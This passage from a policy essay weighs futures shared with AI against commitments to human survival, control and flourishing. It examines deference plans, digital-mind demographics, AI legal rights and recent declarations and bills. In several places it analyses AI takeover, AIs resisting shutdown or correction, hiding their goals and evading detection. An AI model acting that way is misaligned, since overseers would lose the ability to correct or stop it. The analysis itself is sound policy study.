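| Non-domination | People can effectively contest what the AI does | No, because the AI can ignore them |
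| Subsidiarity | The AI decides only what lower levels of government can't handle | Only if its powers are narrow and it keeps to them |
| Institutional resilience | The rest of government can cope if the AI fails | Perhaps, if several independent AIs can cover for one another |

Legitimacy is the most disputed issue. Rost distinguishes reasoning that is hidden from citizens, which better tools might reveal, from reasoning that no human mind could follow. A superintelligence's most useful decisions would probably rest on the second kind, so citizens couldn't judge its justifications even with full access to them. The philosopher Joseph Raz argues that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do, even if they don't understand its thinking. But they must be able to check its record for themselves, and they might not be able to do that with a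 superintelligence.

Subsidiarity is hard to maintain even if the first transfer is small. Legislatures impressed by the AI's work may give it authority over new areas, a crisis may require it to exceed its powers, and the boundaries between areas are often vague. A later parliament can take back some of these powers if the grants are revocable, but otherwise the AI's powers can only grow.

Rost thinks technical progress might repair the failures of accountability and corrigibility in the limited case. It couldn't repair them after an irrevocable handover, because even a perfect method for making AIs accept correction would be useless to people who had given up the power to correct them.

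The framework doesn't independently prove that handover is wrong, since an irrevocable handover fails corrigibility by definition. Rost also draws the conditions mainly from democratic and republican theory, so someone who thinks only results matter could reject several of them. Rost answers that the test isn't rigged, because existing institutions get mixed results on it. Central banks, for instance, largely satisfy accountability.

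### What AI safety researchers propose

Much recent writing by AI safety researchers is about "deferring" or "handing off" to AI. Most of it proposes delegation, but this delegation would become a handover if the AIs proved untrustworthy.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) describes having AIs do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing risks and making strategic decisions. Under full deference, humans could no longer contain the AIs if they were badly misaligned. But the AIs are supposed to accept correction from some group of humans or a human-run institution, and to leave long-run questions of value, such as how to govern Earth, to humans. The first AIs given this role wouldn't have to be perfect if they were good enough to make each generation of successors more trustworthy. Redwood Research says that deferring in a rush would pose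 huge risks and that buying more time would be much better.

If the plan works, humans can take the power back because the AIs let them. The plan is intended as delegation, but it satisfies a lasting commitment to *effective* control only if the AIs' willingness to accept correction counts as part of human control. Sparrow would say it doesn't, but by that standard few parliaments control their armies, since they too rely on the army's willingness to obey.

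The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is harder to classify. It would delay superintelligence until 2040, and Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised the aim as making sure the world is ready when it comes. In the comments, one of its authors says that by the time of the epilogue people should mostly be handing off to the AIs, which might be competent enough at philosophy to solve nearly all the remaining problems. That comment doesn't settle whether people could take the decisions back. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends keeping options open and making new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary, which favours a trial period over a permanent transfer.

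Control may pass to AI without anyone deciding to hand it over. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a companion plan for a responsible AI company with a lead of 1 to 12 months over its competitors. The plan recommends a deliberate, well-prepared handoff, but its authors expect companies to keep building more capable AIs until their staff are too slow to follow what is happening. Neither reading of the Control commitment permits losing control in this way.

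A similar problem arises when a company deliberately hands control to AIs. Its board is entitled to decide who runs the company, but if those AIs could take over the world, the board is also risking everyone else's control. Even if control is only a right to choose, that right belongs to humanity, and a company's board can't exercise it for eight billion people without asking them.

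## Can the commitments be kept in a future shared with digital minds?

A handover puts AI in charge of humans, but digital minds could instead live alongside humans as fellow citizens. Suppose that in 2200 both live on Earth and around several other stars, and neither has conquered the other. Some digital minds are uploads, and others are AIs that never had bodies. They have friends and bad days, and hurting one of them is as wrong as hurting a human.

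A commitment to human survival permits a future shared with digital minds, because humans still exist in it. Whether commitments to human control and human flourishing permit it depends largely on how many digital minds there are and how they and humans divide votes and resources.

### Why digital minds could be numerous and well off

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that digital minds could soon vastly outnumber humans and could get far more wellbeing from the same resources.

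They could become numerous because anyone with enough hardware can copy software exactly and almost at once. If the copies earn enough to pay for more hardware, their numbers can grow exponentially. Suppose there are one million digital minds and the number doubles every year. After 12 years there are about 4.1 billion, and after 13 years there are

1 million × 2^13 ≈ 8.2 billion,

which is more than eight billion humans. A child born when the doubling began would still be at school.

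Digital minds could also take fewer resources to sustain than humans, since they need no food, housing or medicine. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. Fast hardware could let a digital mind experience a thousand years in one calendar year.

Their lives might also be more pleasant. A few moments in a fire can prevent an animal from ever having more offspring, but no single meal can add nearly as many. Natural selection therefore favored intense pain more strongly than intense pleasure, and people who design minds wouldn't have to copy that imbalance. If wellbeing consists in satisfied desires, designers could create minds whose desires are very easy to satisfy, such as a desire that at least fourteen stars exist. If it consists in goods such as knowledge and friendship, digital minds could have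 more of those too.

Shulman and Bostrom call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing a "super-beneficiary". The forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that they conflate two ways digital minds could outweigh humans. One digital mind might benefit more than any human could, or a great many ordinary ones might collectively outweigh us. The objection matters because people may respond differently to the two cases. Someone could refuse to give up their home for a single ecstatic machine, yet accept that eighty billion ordinary people have a claim to most of the land.

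### Equal votes and equal incomes

If eight billion humans and eighty billion digital minds each have one vote, humans hold

8 ÷ (8 + 80) ≈ 9%

of the votes. Humans could still decide a close election, but even if they all voted the same way, they would need about 45% of the digital minds on their side to win. If the digital population kept doubling every year, the human share would fall below 1% within 20 years of the first million.

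A commitment to human control over everything therefore rules out equal citizenship in this world, but a commitment to control over only human affairs might not. Icelanders, for example, govern themselves although they are about 0.005% of the world's people.

The result also depends on whether uploads count as human. If they do, and sixty billion of the eighty billion digital minds are uploads, humans have 77% of the vote.

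Shulman and Bostrom point out that if people could duplicate themselves, we would probably change the rules so that nobody could win an election by making the most copies. For example, someone who made copies might have to share one vote with them. This would prevent vote-rigging, but it could also leave most of the population with almost no say. Suppose all eighty billion digital minds are copies of the first million. They would share one million votes, against eight billion for humans. A copy who had spent thirty years building a separate life would have, on average, one eighty-thousandth of a vote.

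Copying causes a similar problem in Egalitarian Utopia, where humans, cyborgs and uploads live on a guaranteed income. Suppose a government pays $10,000 a year to each of eight billion humans. If eighty billion digital minds join the scheme and its budget stays the same, everyone gets about $909 a year. A human couldn't live on that, though it might be plenty for a digital mind. Paying according to who benefits most would be worse for humans, because the money that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year.

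So humans would need special treatment, or somebody would have to limit the copying of digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom think we would accept similar limits on humans if they could reproduce as quickly. If people could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes, governments would surely require permits, or make parents set aside enough money to support each child.

### How much would humans need?

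A commitment to human flourishing permits the shared future if humans keep enough resources to live well. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. For someone who wants as much total wellbeing as possible, the last division is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They suggest that for ordinary humans it might also be at least 90% as good as giving humans everything, because digital minds could create so much wealth.

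Whether 0.01% of total resources would be enough for humans depends on how rich the future is. If total resources were a million times what they are today, 0.01% would be a hundred times everything humans have now. If they were only a thousand times greater, the same share would be a tenth of what humans have now, and many people would be poor. A guaranteed minimum for each person would protect humans better than a fixed percentage.

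A commitment to the flourishing of all sentient beings could mean that any digital minds that exist must have good lives. Humans would have to share resources with them, but wouldn't have to create them. If the aim is instead to produce as much wellbeing as possible, people may have to create digital minds in enormous numbers. Shulman and Bostrom say that a simple utilitarian view would imply giving everything to super-beneficiaries, which gain far more wellbeing from the same resources than humans do, and letting humanity perish once it was no longer useful.

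They cite the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who argues that this is a reason not to create such beings. Someone who accepts his argument has to act early, because after thirteen years of doubling, eight billion of these minds would already exist and people would have to decide how to treat them.

### Five ways to share power

The table compares five arrangements by how much they leave humans in control.

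| Arrangement | Do humans control everything? | Do humans control their own affairs? |
|---|---|---|
| Human rule over all minds | Yes | Yes |
| A human veto over shared laws | No, they can block changes but not choose them | Mostly |
| Separate territories | No | Yes, while the border holds |
| Shared institutions that protect minorities | No | Only where the constitution protects them |
| Legal rights for AI, as a basis for trade | Yes, if only humans make the laws | Yes, on the same condition |

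### Human rule over all minds

In Tegmark's Enslaved God scenario, humans confine a superintelligence and use whatever it invents. This is the clearest example of human rule. If digital minds matter morally, the obvious objection is that this is slavery. Tegmark notes that slave owners have claimed that slaves were inferior or better off enslaved, and that people defend our treatment of animals and machines in similar terms.

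He considers several ways of making the arrangement more ethical. Designers might build an AI that enjoys serving, one that has no emotions, or a "zombie" that has no experiences at all. Or they might let the AI enjoy a virtual world of its own as long as it spends some of its time working for us.

An AI that enjoys its work is better off than one that hates it, but its owners chose its tastes to suit themselves. An AI without consciousness can't be wronged in this way, but a world of such AIs isn't a shared future, because only the humans in it matter. Giving an AI a virtual world might make it more likely to try to escape, since more computing power would enrich that world.

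### A human veto

Humans and digital minds might instead make laws together, with a human assembly able to block any of them. This would stop the digital majority from voting to take all the humans' land. But this veto would also let humans, as 9% of the population, indefinitely block any law the other 91% wanted. Until 1911, Britain's unelected House of Lords could block almost any bill that the elected House of Commons had passed. After the Lords rejected a budget in 1909, Parliament replaced this veto with a power to delay for most bills.

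Delay alone could seriously burden digital minds. If they think a thousand times faster than humans, an assembly that takes a month to consider a bill keeps them waiting for what feels like 83 years. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away, so digital minds living there would wait over eight years for an answer from Earth, or more than 8,000 years as they experience time.

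A veto limited to laws about human bodies, human territory and the veto itself would avoid most of this. It would give humans control over their own affairs but not over civilisation as a whole. It would also need a means of enforcement, or the digital majority could ignore it.

### Separate territories

In Libertarian Utopia, as Conn summarises it, humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences coexist peacefully thanks to property rights. Superintelligent AIs own most of the machine zones, all kinds of minds mix in other zones, and some zones are only for humans. These began when groups of people agreed that nobody there could sell property to non-humans. Life in them is much like life today, but with less poverty and disease.

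This gives humans control over a territory, but only while their much stronger neighbours respect the border. Tegmark asks why they would, when they don't need humans for anything. He cites the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who suggests AIs will respect humans for having given rise to them. Tegmark replies that our DNA gave rise to us, and we still thwart its "goals" with birth control.

Even AIs that obeyed the law could end up with the land. They might persuade people to campaign against the ban on sales, or offer to cure a sick child in return for a farm. A ban that nobody could lift would prevent this, but it would also bind every later generation.

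Borders also don't protect the people and minds inside them. In Tegmark's version, where the law protects only property, someone could legally torture an uploaded copy of an enemy. To prevent that, the territories would need at least some shared laws and someone to enforce them.

### Shared institutions that protect minorities

A shared government could give everyone a vote and use its constitution to guarantee humans some land, a minimum income and their own courts. Shulman and Bostrom compare this to how we already protect groups that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family.

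But a 91% majority could presumably amend the constitution. Shulman and Bostrom suggest making sure that most digital minds have good lives, want to preserve the arrangement, and design their successors to want it too. Humans' safety would then depend on minds that people had engineered to agree with them.

Many of us would object if parents edited an embryo's genes to make the child obedient. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a human child has a natural starting point that parents can leave alone, but programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences. They add that a well-designed mind might feel no conflict between respecting humans and pursuing its other interests.

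Their first reply shows that programmers can't avoid choosing, but it doesn't show that they may choose whatever benefits them. Parents can't avoid influencing their children either, but we still think it wrong to bring up a child to be an unpaid servant. A mind's agreement to an arrangement is also poor evidence that the arrangement is fair if someone built that agreement in, since the same method could produce minds content to be slaves.

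A better test is whether we would accept the arrangement if the roles were reversed. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a similar test, based on the principle that beings with the same abilities and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. By that standard, a guaranteed income for humans who can't compete is easier to defend if obsolete digital minds receive one too.

### Legal rights and peaceful trade

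Humans might also be safer if AIs had some of the legal rights that companies have. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that current law encourages conflict. An AI company owns its systems and has good reason to switch off or reprogram any whose goals differ from the company's. A capable AI therefore has reason to resist, which gives people more reason to strike first.

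They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither attacked. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

Salib and Goldstein propose that AIs be able to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI could then trade a vaccine for computing time, and a court could enforce the deal. A court couldn't enforce a contract not to attack, because no court would be left after a successful attack. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got from a surprise attack.

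Salib and Goldstein leave out the fact that people and AIs may care less about later gains, and say that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. That isn't always true. If each trade counts for only a fraction δ as much as the one before, an endless series of trades is worth

3 ÷ (1 − δ),

which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. An AI that traded once a day would have to discount the future by less than about 20% a year, and one that traded once a year by less than 0.06%. So in this model, trade keeps the peace only if the AI is patient or trades often.

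AIs might want to trade with humans even if the AIs were better at everything. Salib and Goldstein compare them to a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Doing it would cost her $500 in lost work, so she pays an accountant $300 instead. An AI short of computer chips might likewise pay humans to look after its servers, since human labor wouldn't use up any of its chips.

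But humans do need energy. If an AI were short of it, Salib and Goldstein say, the AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve. They accept that trade would also fail to protect humans who had nothing an AI wanted, or who faced an AI that could conquer them with almost no effort or loss. This is the most serious problem with the proposal, because those humans would need protection most. Trade wouldn't protect obsolete digital minds either. Shulman and Bostrom warn that unlimited copying could push wages down to the cost of running a machine, and that owners might keep deleting older minds to make room for better ones.

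Because war destroys resources, humans have some protection even when they have nothing to sell. Suppose an AI has a 99.9% chance of winning a war that would destroy 0.1% of all resources. By fighting, it would get about 99.8% of resources on average, so it should be willing to leave humans up to 0.2% to avoid a war, twenty times the 0.01% in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise. The AI might still offer much less, because humans could expect almost nothing from fighting.

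*Consider granting AIs freedom*, a forum post, argues that AIs with legal rights would have less reason to hide their goals. A commenter answers that under any set of laws, some AIs will gain by breaking them. For example, an AI that benefits from owning property might benefit even more if it also secretly released a pandemic. The author replies that an AI of roughly human ability would risk being shut down if it committed crimes. That is a good reply, but it becomes weaker as AIs get better at avoiding detection.

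*Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) reports that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has already proposed "non-human corporations". AIs could own property without having votes, as foreign companies do in many countries. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on votes for AIs, but they oppose giving AIs a right to reproduce, to improve themselves or to have extensive privacy. If only humans made the laws and decided which AIs could be copied, even a commitment to human control over everything would permit AIs to own property under these limits. A commitment to the flourishing of all sentient beings might not, because Salib and Goldstein chose these rights for human safety and say that AI welfare may eventually matter too.

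### Would these minds feel anything?

Nobody yet knows whether AI systems have experiences that matter morally. In August 2025, Anthropic let two of its Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, partly in case the models had interests of their own, but said it was highly uncertain whether they did. *Functional Emotions and the Pope's Encyclical on AI*, a 2026 newsletter on digital minds, reports one commentator's view that the science of consciousness is too unsettled for quick dismissals. It also describes a dispute about souls that has a secular counterpart. The philosopher Brian Cutter suggests that a sufficiently human-like machine could be a fitting recipient for a soul. Bálint Békefi replies that we know how engineers make these systems, so mimicry better explains why they seem human.

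Some legislators want to settle by law whether AI systems are conscious. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (Alexander and Caviola, 2026) reports that a Wisconsin bill would have declared that they are not, though passing it would not have affected whether they are conscious.

Society could believe that conscious AIs are not conscious, or that unconscious AIs are. In *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024) judge the first mistake to be worse. People might then cause suffering on a scale never seen before, perhaps more than we cause animals in farming and research. The second mistake might lead people to neglect humans and animals for the sake of machines that feel nothing.

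Which mistake is worse also depends on the rights involved. Society loses very little if it bans the torture of AIs and they turn out to feel nothing. But if it gives eighty billion unconscious machines equal votes, humans lose control of their civilisation without anyone benefiting, and they might not get it back because the machines could outvote them. It therefore makes sense to protect AIs from cruelty on fairly weak evidence that they are conscious, but to require much stronger evidence before giving them votes or an unlimited right to make copies.

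Waiting for scientists to settle whether digital minds are conscious could also do harm. If the first million are conscious and their number doubles every year during the investigation, more than eight billion conscious beings will have no vote after thirteen years. Fernandez and colleagues recommend that nobody intentionally build conscious AI for now, and the Pro-Human AI Declaration, quoted in *The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds*, also opposes designing AI that would deserve personhood. But without a reliable test for consciousness, developers could create such minds by accident. Limiting how many copies developers can run would at least reduce the number of conscious minds created this way.

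## What do existing declarations and bills promise, and which futures do they leave open?

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is one of several public texts about what AI must not do to humanity. People usually write such texts to win signatures or votes, and vague wording helps. The test is based on the wording, so its result may surprise some signatories.

None of these texts binds anyone yet. One is a bill that the US Congress hasn't passed, one is a voluntary agreement between AI companies, and the rest are appeals.

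### The 2023 statement on extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement signed by hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and lists that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The statement names only extinction, so it is a Survival commitment, most naturally understood as being about the survival of the species. Read strictly, it rules out Conquerors but permits the Zookeeper, the Benevolent Dictator and the reserve of 10,000 people. Even someone who wanted AI to succeed us could sign it in good faith if they took "extinction" to mean leaving no successors.

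But people weigh a "priority" against other priorities. A signatory who thought that curing most diseases was worth a 1% chance of extinction could build the AI without breaking any promise. Taken literally, the statement excludes no future, which may be part of why people who were building advanced AI could sign it.

### A prohibition with two conditions

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 is stricter. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that "it will be done safely and controllably" (full text in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Superintelligence here means AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, said it wasn't a ban "in the usual sense"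 but a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

As long as the prohibition lasts and everyone obeys it, it rules out any future that starts with somebody building a superintelligence, including the Zookeeper, the Benevolent Dictator and the Protector God. It still allows the AI lending future, in which the banks' systems only have to be cheaper and more reliable than loan officers. It also allows 1984, where the surveillance state might be good at enforcing the prohibition.

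Once both conditions are met, the signatories ask for nothing more. Scientists would have agreed that people could control the AI, but the statement doesn't specify which people, and a superintelligence that obeyed a single dictator would be controllable. The statement also doesn't prevent people from giving up control voluntarily. They could build a controllable AI in 2045, with every scientist's approval, and vote in 2046 to stop controlling it.

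"Public buy-in" is also vague, because it could mean the public of one country or of the whole world. The Future of Life Institute, which launched the statement, published a poll with it, but only of Americans, who are about 4% of the people whose future is at stake. In that poll, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone who didn't choose the status quo, including anybody with no opinion.

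### The Pro-Human AI Declaration, clause by clause

The Declaration of March 2026 has a preamble and 33 clauses. More than 900 people have signed it, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice.

The preamble contrasts two paths. The first is a "race to replace", in which AI takes over from people as creators, carers and companions, then in most jobs and decision-making roles. The preamble adds that an "influential fringe" wants to alter or replace humanity itself. The second path is one in which controllable AI tools make people more capable, and those who control the technology answer to human needs "in support of human flourishing".

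The table applies the whole text to the futures discussed so far.

| Future | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Conquerors | Rules out | Humanity "must remain in control" |
| Descendants | Rules out | The same, and AI should not supplant family bonds |
| Everyone freely uploads | Undecided | No definition of "humanity" |
| A war with obedient AI kills half of humanity | Largely permits | No clause protects the lives of people in general |
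| Zookeeper, Benevolent Dictator, Protector God | Rules out | Humans must be able to override AI |
| Gradual disempowerment | Rules out the result | AI development must not severely limit humanity's options |
| Delegation that people can revoke | Permits | Humans choose "how and whether to delegate" |
| Permanent handover after a referendum | Rules out | AI development must not irreversibly limit human agency |
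| A dictator with obedient AI | Rules out | AI must be free from authoritarian interests |
| Equal citizenship with AIs | Rules out | No legal personhood for AI |
| Equal citizenship with uploads | Undecided | An upload may or may not be an "AI system" |
| Reversion by free vote | Permits | Only the preamble mentions flourishing |

#### Survival

The Declaration has no clause on extinction, but its first clause already rules out humanity's replacement, because humanity can't remain in control if it no longer exists.

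The people now alive get much less protection. Suppose two governments fight a war with AI systems that follow orders perfectly, and four billion people die. Humans gave every order, and the survivors still run the world. One clause forbids designing AI so that it can control weapons of mass destruction, but the governments could use ordinary weapons or have human officers fire the missiles. Another calls for criminal penalties for executives responsible for AI systems that cause "catastrophic harm", but those penalties would come only after the deaths. A clause against using AI for mass killing would have filled this gap, and probably few of the signatories would have objected.

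The preamble also describes "altering" humanity as undesirable, but no clause addresses it. The Declaration doesn't settle whether people who gradually replaced their bodies and brains with machinery would still count as humanity. If they would, they could govern everything and still comply with the first clause after the last *Homo sapiens* had died.

#### Control

The first clause, titled "Human Control Is Non-Negotiable", requires humanity to remain in control and adds that humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". If 80% of the world voted to give AI permanent power, those voters could argue that they were choosing to delegate.

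The rest of the text contradicts that argument. Delegating a task usually means being able to take it back, and a later clause forbids AI development to "irreversibly limit our agency over our future", which a permanent handover would do. It seems strained to reply that the voters, rather than AI development, would be limiting human agency, because they could do so only with an AI that somebody had developed to rule. The referendum would satisfy another clause, which requires democratic support for decisions about AI's role in transforming society, but it wouldn't cancel the ban on irreversible limits.

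Under another clause, humans should have both the "authority and capacity" to understand, guide and override AI systems. Authority corresponds to formal control and capacity to effective control, and few texts include both. Because this clause does, it rules out both a treaty that makes an AI's powers legally permanent and a bank that can't lend without its AI.

Most of the clauses on control concern particular systems. They call for off-switches, honest accounts of what a system can do, and review before anyone develops a highly autonomous AI. Only the few clauses about the direction of civilisation matter for gradual disempowerment. A state that would lose 63% of its revenue by switching off its machines has severely limited its options, so the Declaration rules out that result. But it does not require any company to stop automating, and no company could have caused the result alone.

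The clause on sharing AI's benefits might not help either, since a state could pay everyone an income and still not need them. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the largest federation of American unions, supported the Declaration's principles in spirit and attached a supplement. In it, the institute calls for workers to help shape AI so that the technology doesn't lead to "the displacement of workers". Read strictly, that demand would stop gradual disempowerment at the first step, but it would also have prohibited tractors, which displaced farm workers.

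The Declaration repeats the two conditions of the Statement on Superintelligence, but its other clauses still apply after scientists and the public are satisfied. Even a superintelligence that everybody wanted would need an off-switch, and nobody would be allowed to design it to resist shutdown. That rules out the Gatekeeper, which can't work if people can switch it off.

#### Flourishing

No clause promises that human lives will go well, but several protect things that many people think a good life contains, such as family, friendship, faith communities and a childhood free from manipulative chatbots. These clauses are close to an objective list theory of wellbeing. For example, the clause on relationships makes no exception for a man who is entirely happy with an AI companion and doesn't want friends, while a hedonist would think he needs no protection.

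These clauses limit what AI and its makers may do to people, so a society can be miserable without breaking any of them. If humanity freely voted to give up modern technology and half its children then died young, no clause would be broken, because no AI would have harmed anyone. A society like the one in *1984* that relied on human informers would also break no clause, because the clause on liberty covers only what AI does.

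The Declaration treats human control as "non-negotiable" and flourishing as an aim, so anyone who follows it must reject the Benevolent Dictator even if every human would be better off under it. Some signatories would surely accept that, but others may have signed because they were worried about their children's phone use, and never considered the choice between control and flourishing.

#### Personhood

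Under the Declaration's clause on personhood, nobody may grant AI systems legal personhood, and nobody should design them "such that they deserve personhood". If developers obeyed the second part, no AI would be denied personhood it deserved. But a developer might create an AI that deserved personhood by accident, or in a country that ignored the Declaration. Governments would then have to deny personhood to a being that deserved it in the Declaration's own terms, and no clause covers whether its owner could delete it.

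The clause probably also excludes the rights that Salib and Goldstein propose for AIs, because the law normally gives those rights only to legal persons. It would therefore rule out one way of keeping peace with existing AI systems in order to prevent them from becoming fellow citizens.

### What the voters chose between

The Future of Life Institute, which signed the Declaration, sponsored a poll to accompany it. Its *New Poll* (2026) covers 1,004 likely US voters, who answered online on 19 and 20 February. The margin of error is 4.7 percentage points, higher than the roughly 3.1 for a simple random sample of that size, presumably because of the weighting. The main results are far too lopsided for either margin to matter.

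The main question asked voters to choose between two visions, described here as the institute summarises them. In the first, AI serves people and doesn't replace them, humans stay in charge, society prevents concentrations of power, children and relationships are protected, privacy rights are strong, and companies are accountable for harm. In the second, AI progresses quickly, governments avoid heavy rules, safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets determine what works. Of the voters asked, 80% chose the first vision and 10% chose the second.

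Suppose one voter fears extinction, a second wants people to govern themselves, and a third worries about her son's relationship with a chatbot. All three would choose the first vision, but they might disagree about the Benevolent Dictator. The phrase "doesn't replace them" is also ambiguous, because it could mean replacing people in their jobs or replacing the human species.

On a narrower question that comes closer to a Control commitment, 77% agreed that AI must stay under human control, with people deciding what to delegate and able to stop systems when needed. Only 11% preferred to give AI more independence. But the question offered "speed and scale" as the reason for independence, and few people care deeply about scale. More might have preferred independence if the reason had been a cure for dementia.

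Voters also rated principles separately: 69% agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until it met the Declaration's conditions, and 9% disagreed. That question combines safety, control and public support, so someone who cared about only one of them would probably still agree. None of the published results separates support for survival from support for control, or shows how much flourishing people would give up to keep control.

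Two blunter questions would do more to separate the commitments:

- Would you accept permanent rule by an AI if it ended poverty and disease?
- Would it be bad if humans died out peacefully and happier AIs took their place?

### The Nobel laureates' declaration

In July 2026 an assembly of Nobel laureates and other experts met at the Vatican to discuss AI and nuclear weapons. The Elders' *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) gives the full text of their declaration. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, quotes passages from the same text but calls it the "Rome Declaration", probably because the participants announced it at Rome's city hall.

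The declaration ends by warning that "our survival and the survival of future generations are at stake". This gives a reason to act but doesn't promise survival. The laureates do address Self-Destruction, a future that most AI texts neglect, by calling for the complete elimination of nuclear weapons within an agreed period. That would remove one of the most likely ways for humanity to wipe itself out.

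The laureates' firmest demand about control is that no automated system should make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. An AI could comply and still effectively make the decision. It might tell a president that missiles will land in ten minutes and recommend a launch. The president might then have four minutes to choose and no other source of information. The laureates seem aware of this problem, because they warn that AI leaves little time for human judgment and ask nuclear states to extend decision time.

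They also oppose "fully-automated recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI without people, unless someone can monitor and halt it. This condition requires control over a particular system. A laboratory could still go ahead if it had a working off-switch or kept a single person involved.

The text's section on nuclear weapons would permit a Benevolent Dictator that had abolished them, but its commitment to human rights would not. The laureates want AI to be in alignment with humanity's interests, including "respect for human rights". Under the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, everyone has the right to take part in the government of their country. An AI that took that right away would violate human rights, however well it looked after people.

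Two weeks later, more than 1,300 AI developers and company leaders issued an appeal, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Clarke, they warned that automating AI research could speed up progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that work. They promised no particular future, but the ability to slow AI down would give the world more effective control over it.

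### The White House Accord

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should have four layers of control:

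1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal requirements, though it mentions that laws might follow. Trump called it "morally binding", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums it up as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

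All four layers concern a company's control over its own models. A company could follow the accord perfectly, with an AI that never breaks into anything and auditors who find nothing wrong, and still supply every bank in the lending example. Its chief executive could also use the same obedient AI to gain power over the whole economy, and the board committee would have no duty under these four layers to object. The accord leaves open who steers civilisation and how well people live, though it would make some takeovers less likely, since an AI that nobody can monitor is more dangerous than one that people watch closely.

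### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would be binding if it passed. Three weeks earlier, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office had presented it as a way to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans can't control.

Sanders and Casar's bill would ban AI for what it is able to do, whether or not humans can control it. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill has two definitions of superintelligence. One covers AI that outperforms human thinking in most domains or tasks, and the other covers AI that could work out how to destroy or disempower humanity and then do it. The sponsors' earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, mentioned only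 disempowerment in the second definition, so the later wording covers threats to human survival as well as to human control.

The bill would therefore ban even a perfectly obedient superintelligence. The Statement on Superintelligence would allow one after its two conditions were met, but the bill has no such conditions. It rules out both the utopian and brutal forms of Enslaved God, the Benevolent Dictator, and every other future that needs a superintelligence built in the United States. The bill doesn't promise anyone a good life, although Casar said it would still let other AI produce medical breakthroughs.

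The bill would also ban systems with any of six "precursor" traits. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify one's own functions. Another is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece, objects that the sponsors describe today's models as able to automate research, so the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. The objection is strong if the sponsors meant to ban only future systems. Someone with a strict Control commitment might answer that the last safe moment to stop is before AI can improve itself, and accept a ban on AI already in use.

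Work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, would pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department. A fixed threshold covers fewer capable systems as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a system that takes 8 × 10^25 operations to train today would take 5 × 10^24 in four years, which is below the threshold.

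The bill only partly protects against gradual disempowerment. It would stop a company from replacing its staff with one AI that was better than people at most tasks. But the company could instead use fifty specialised systems, each better than people at a single job, and none of them would have to be a superintelligence or have a precursor trait.

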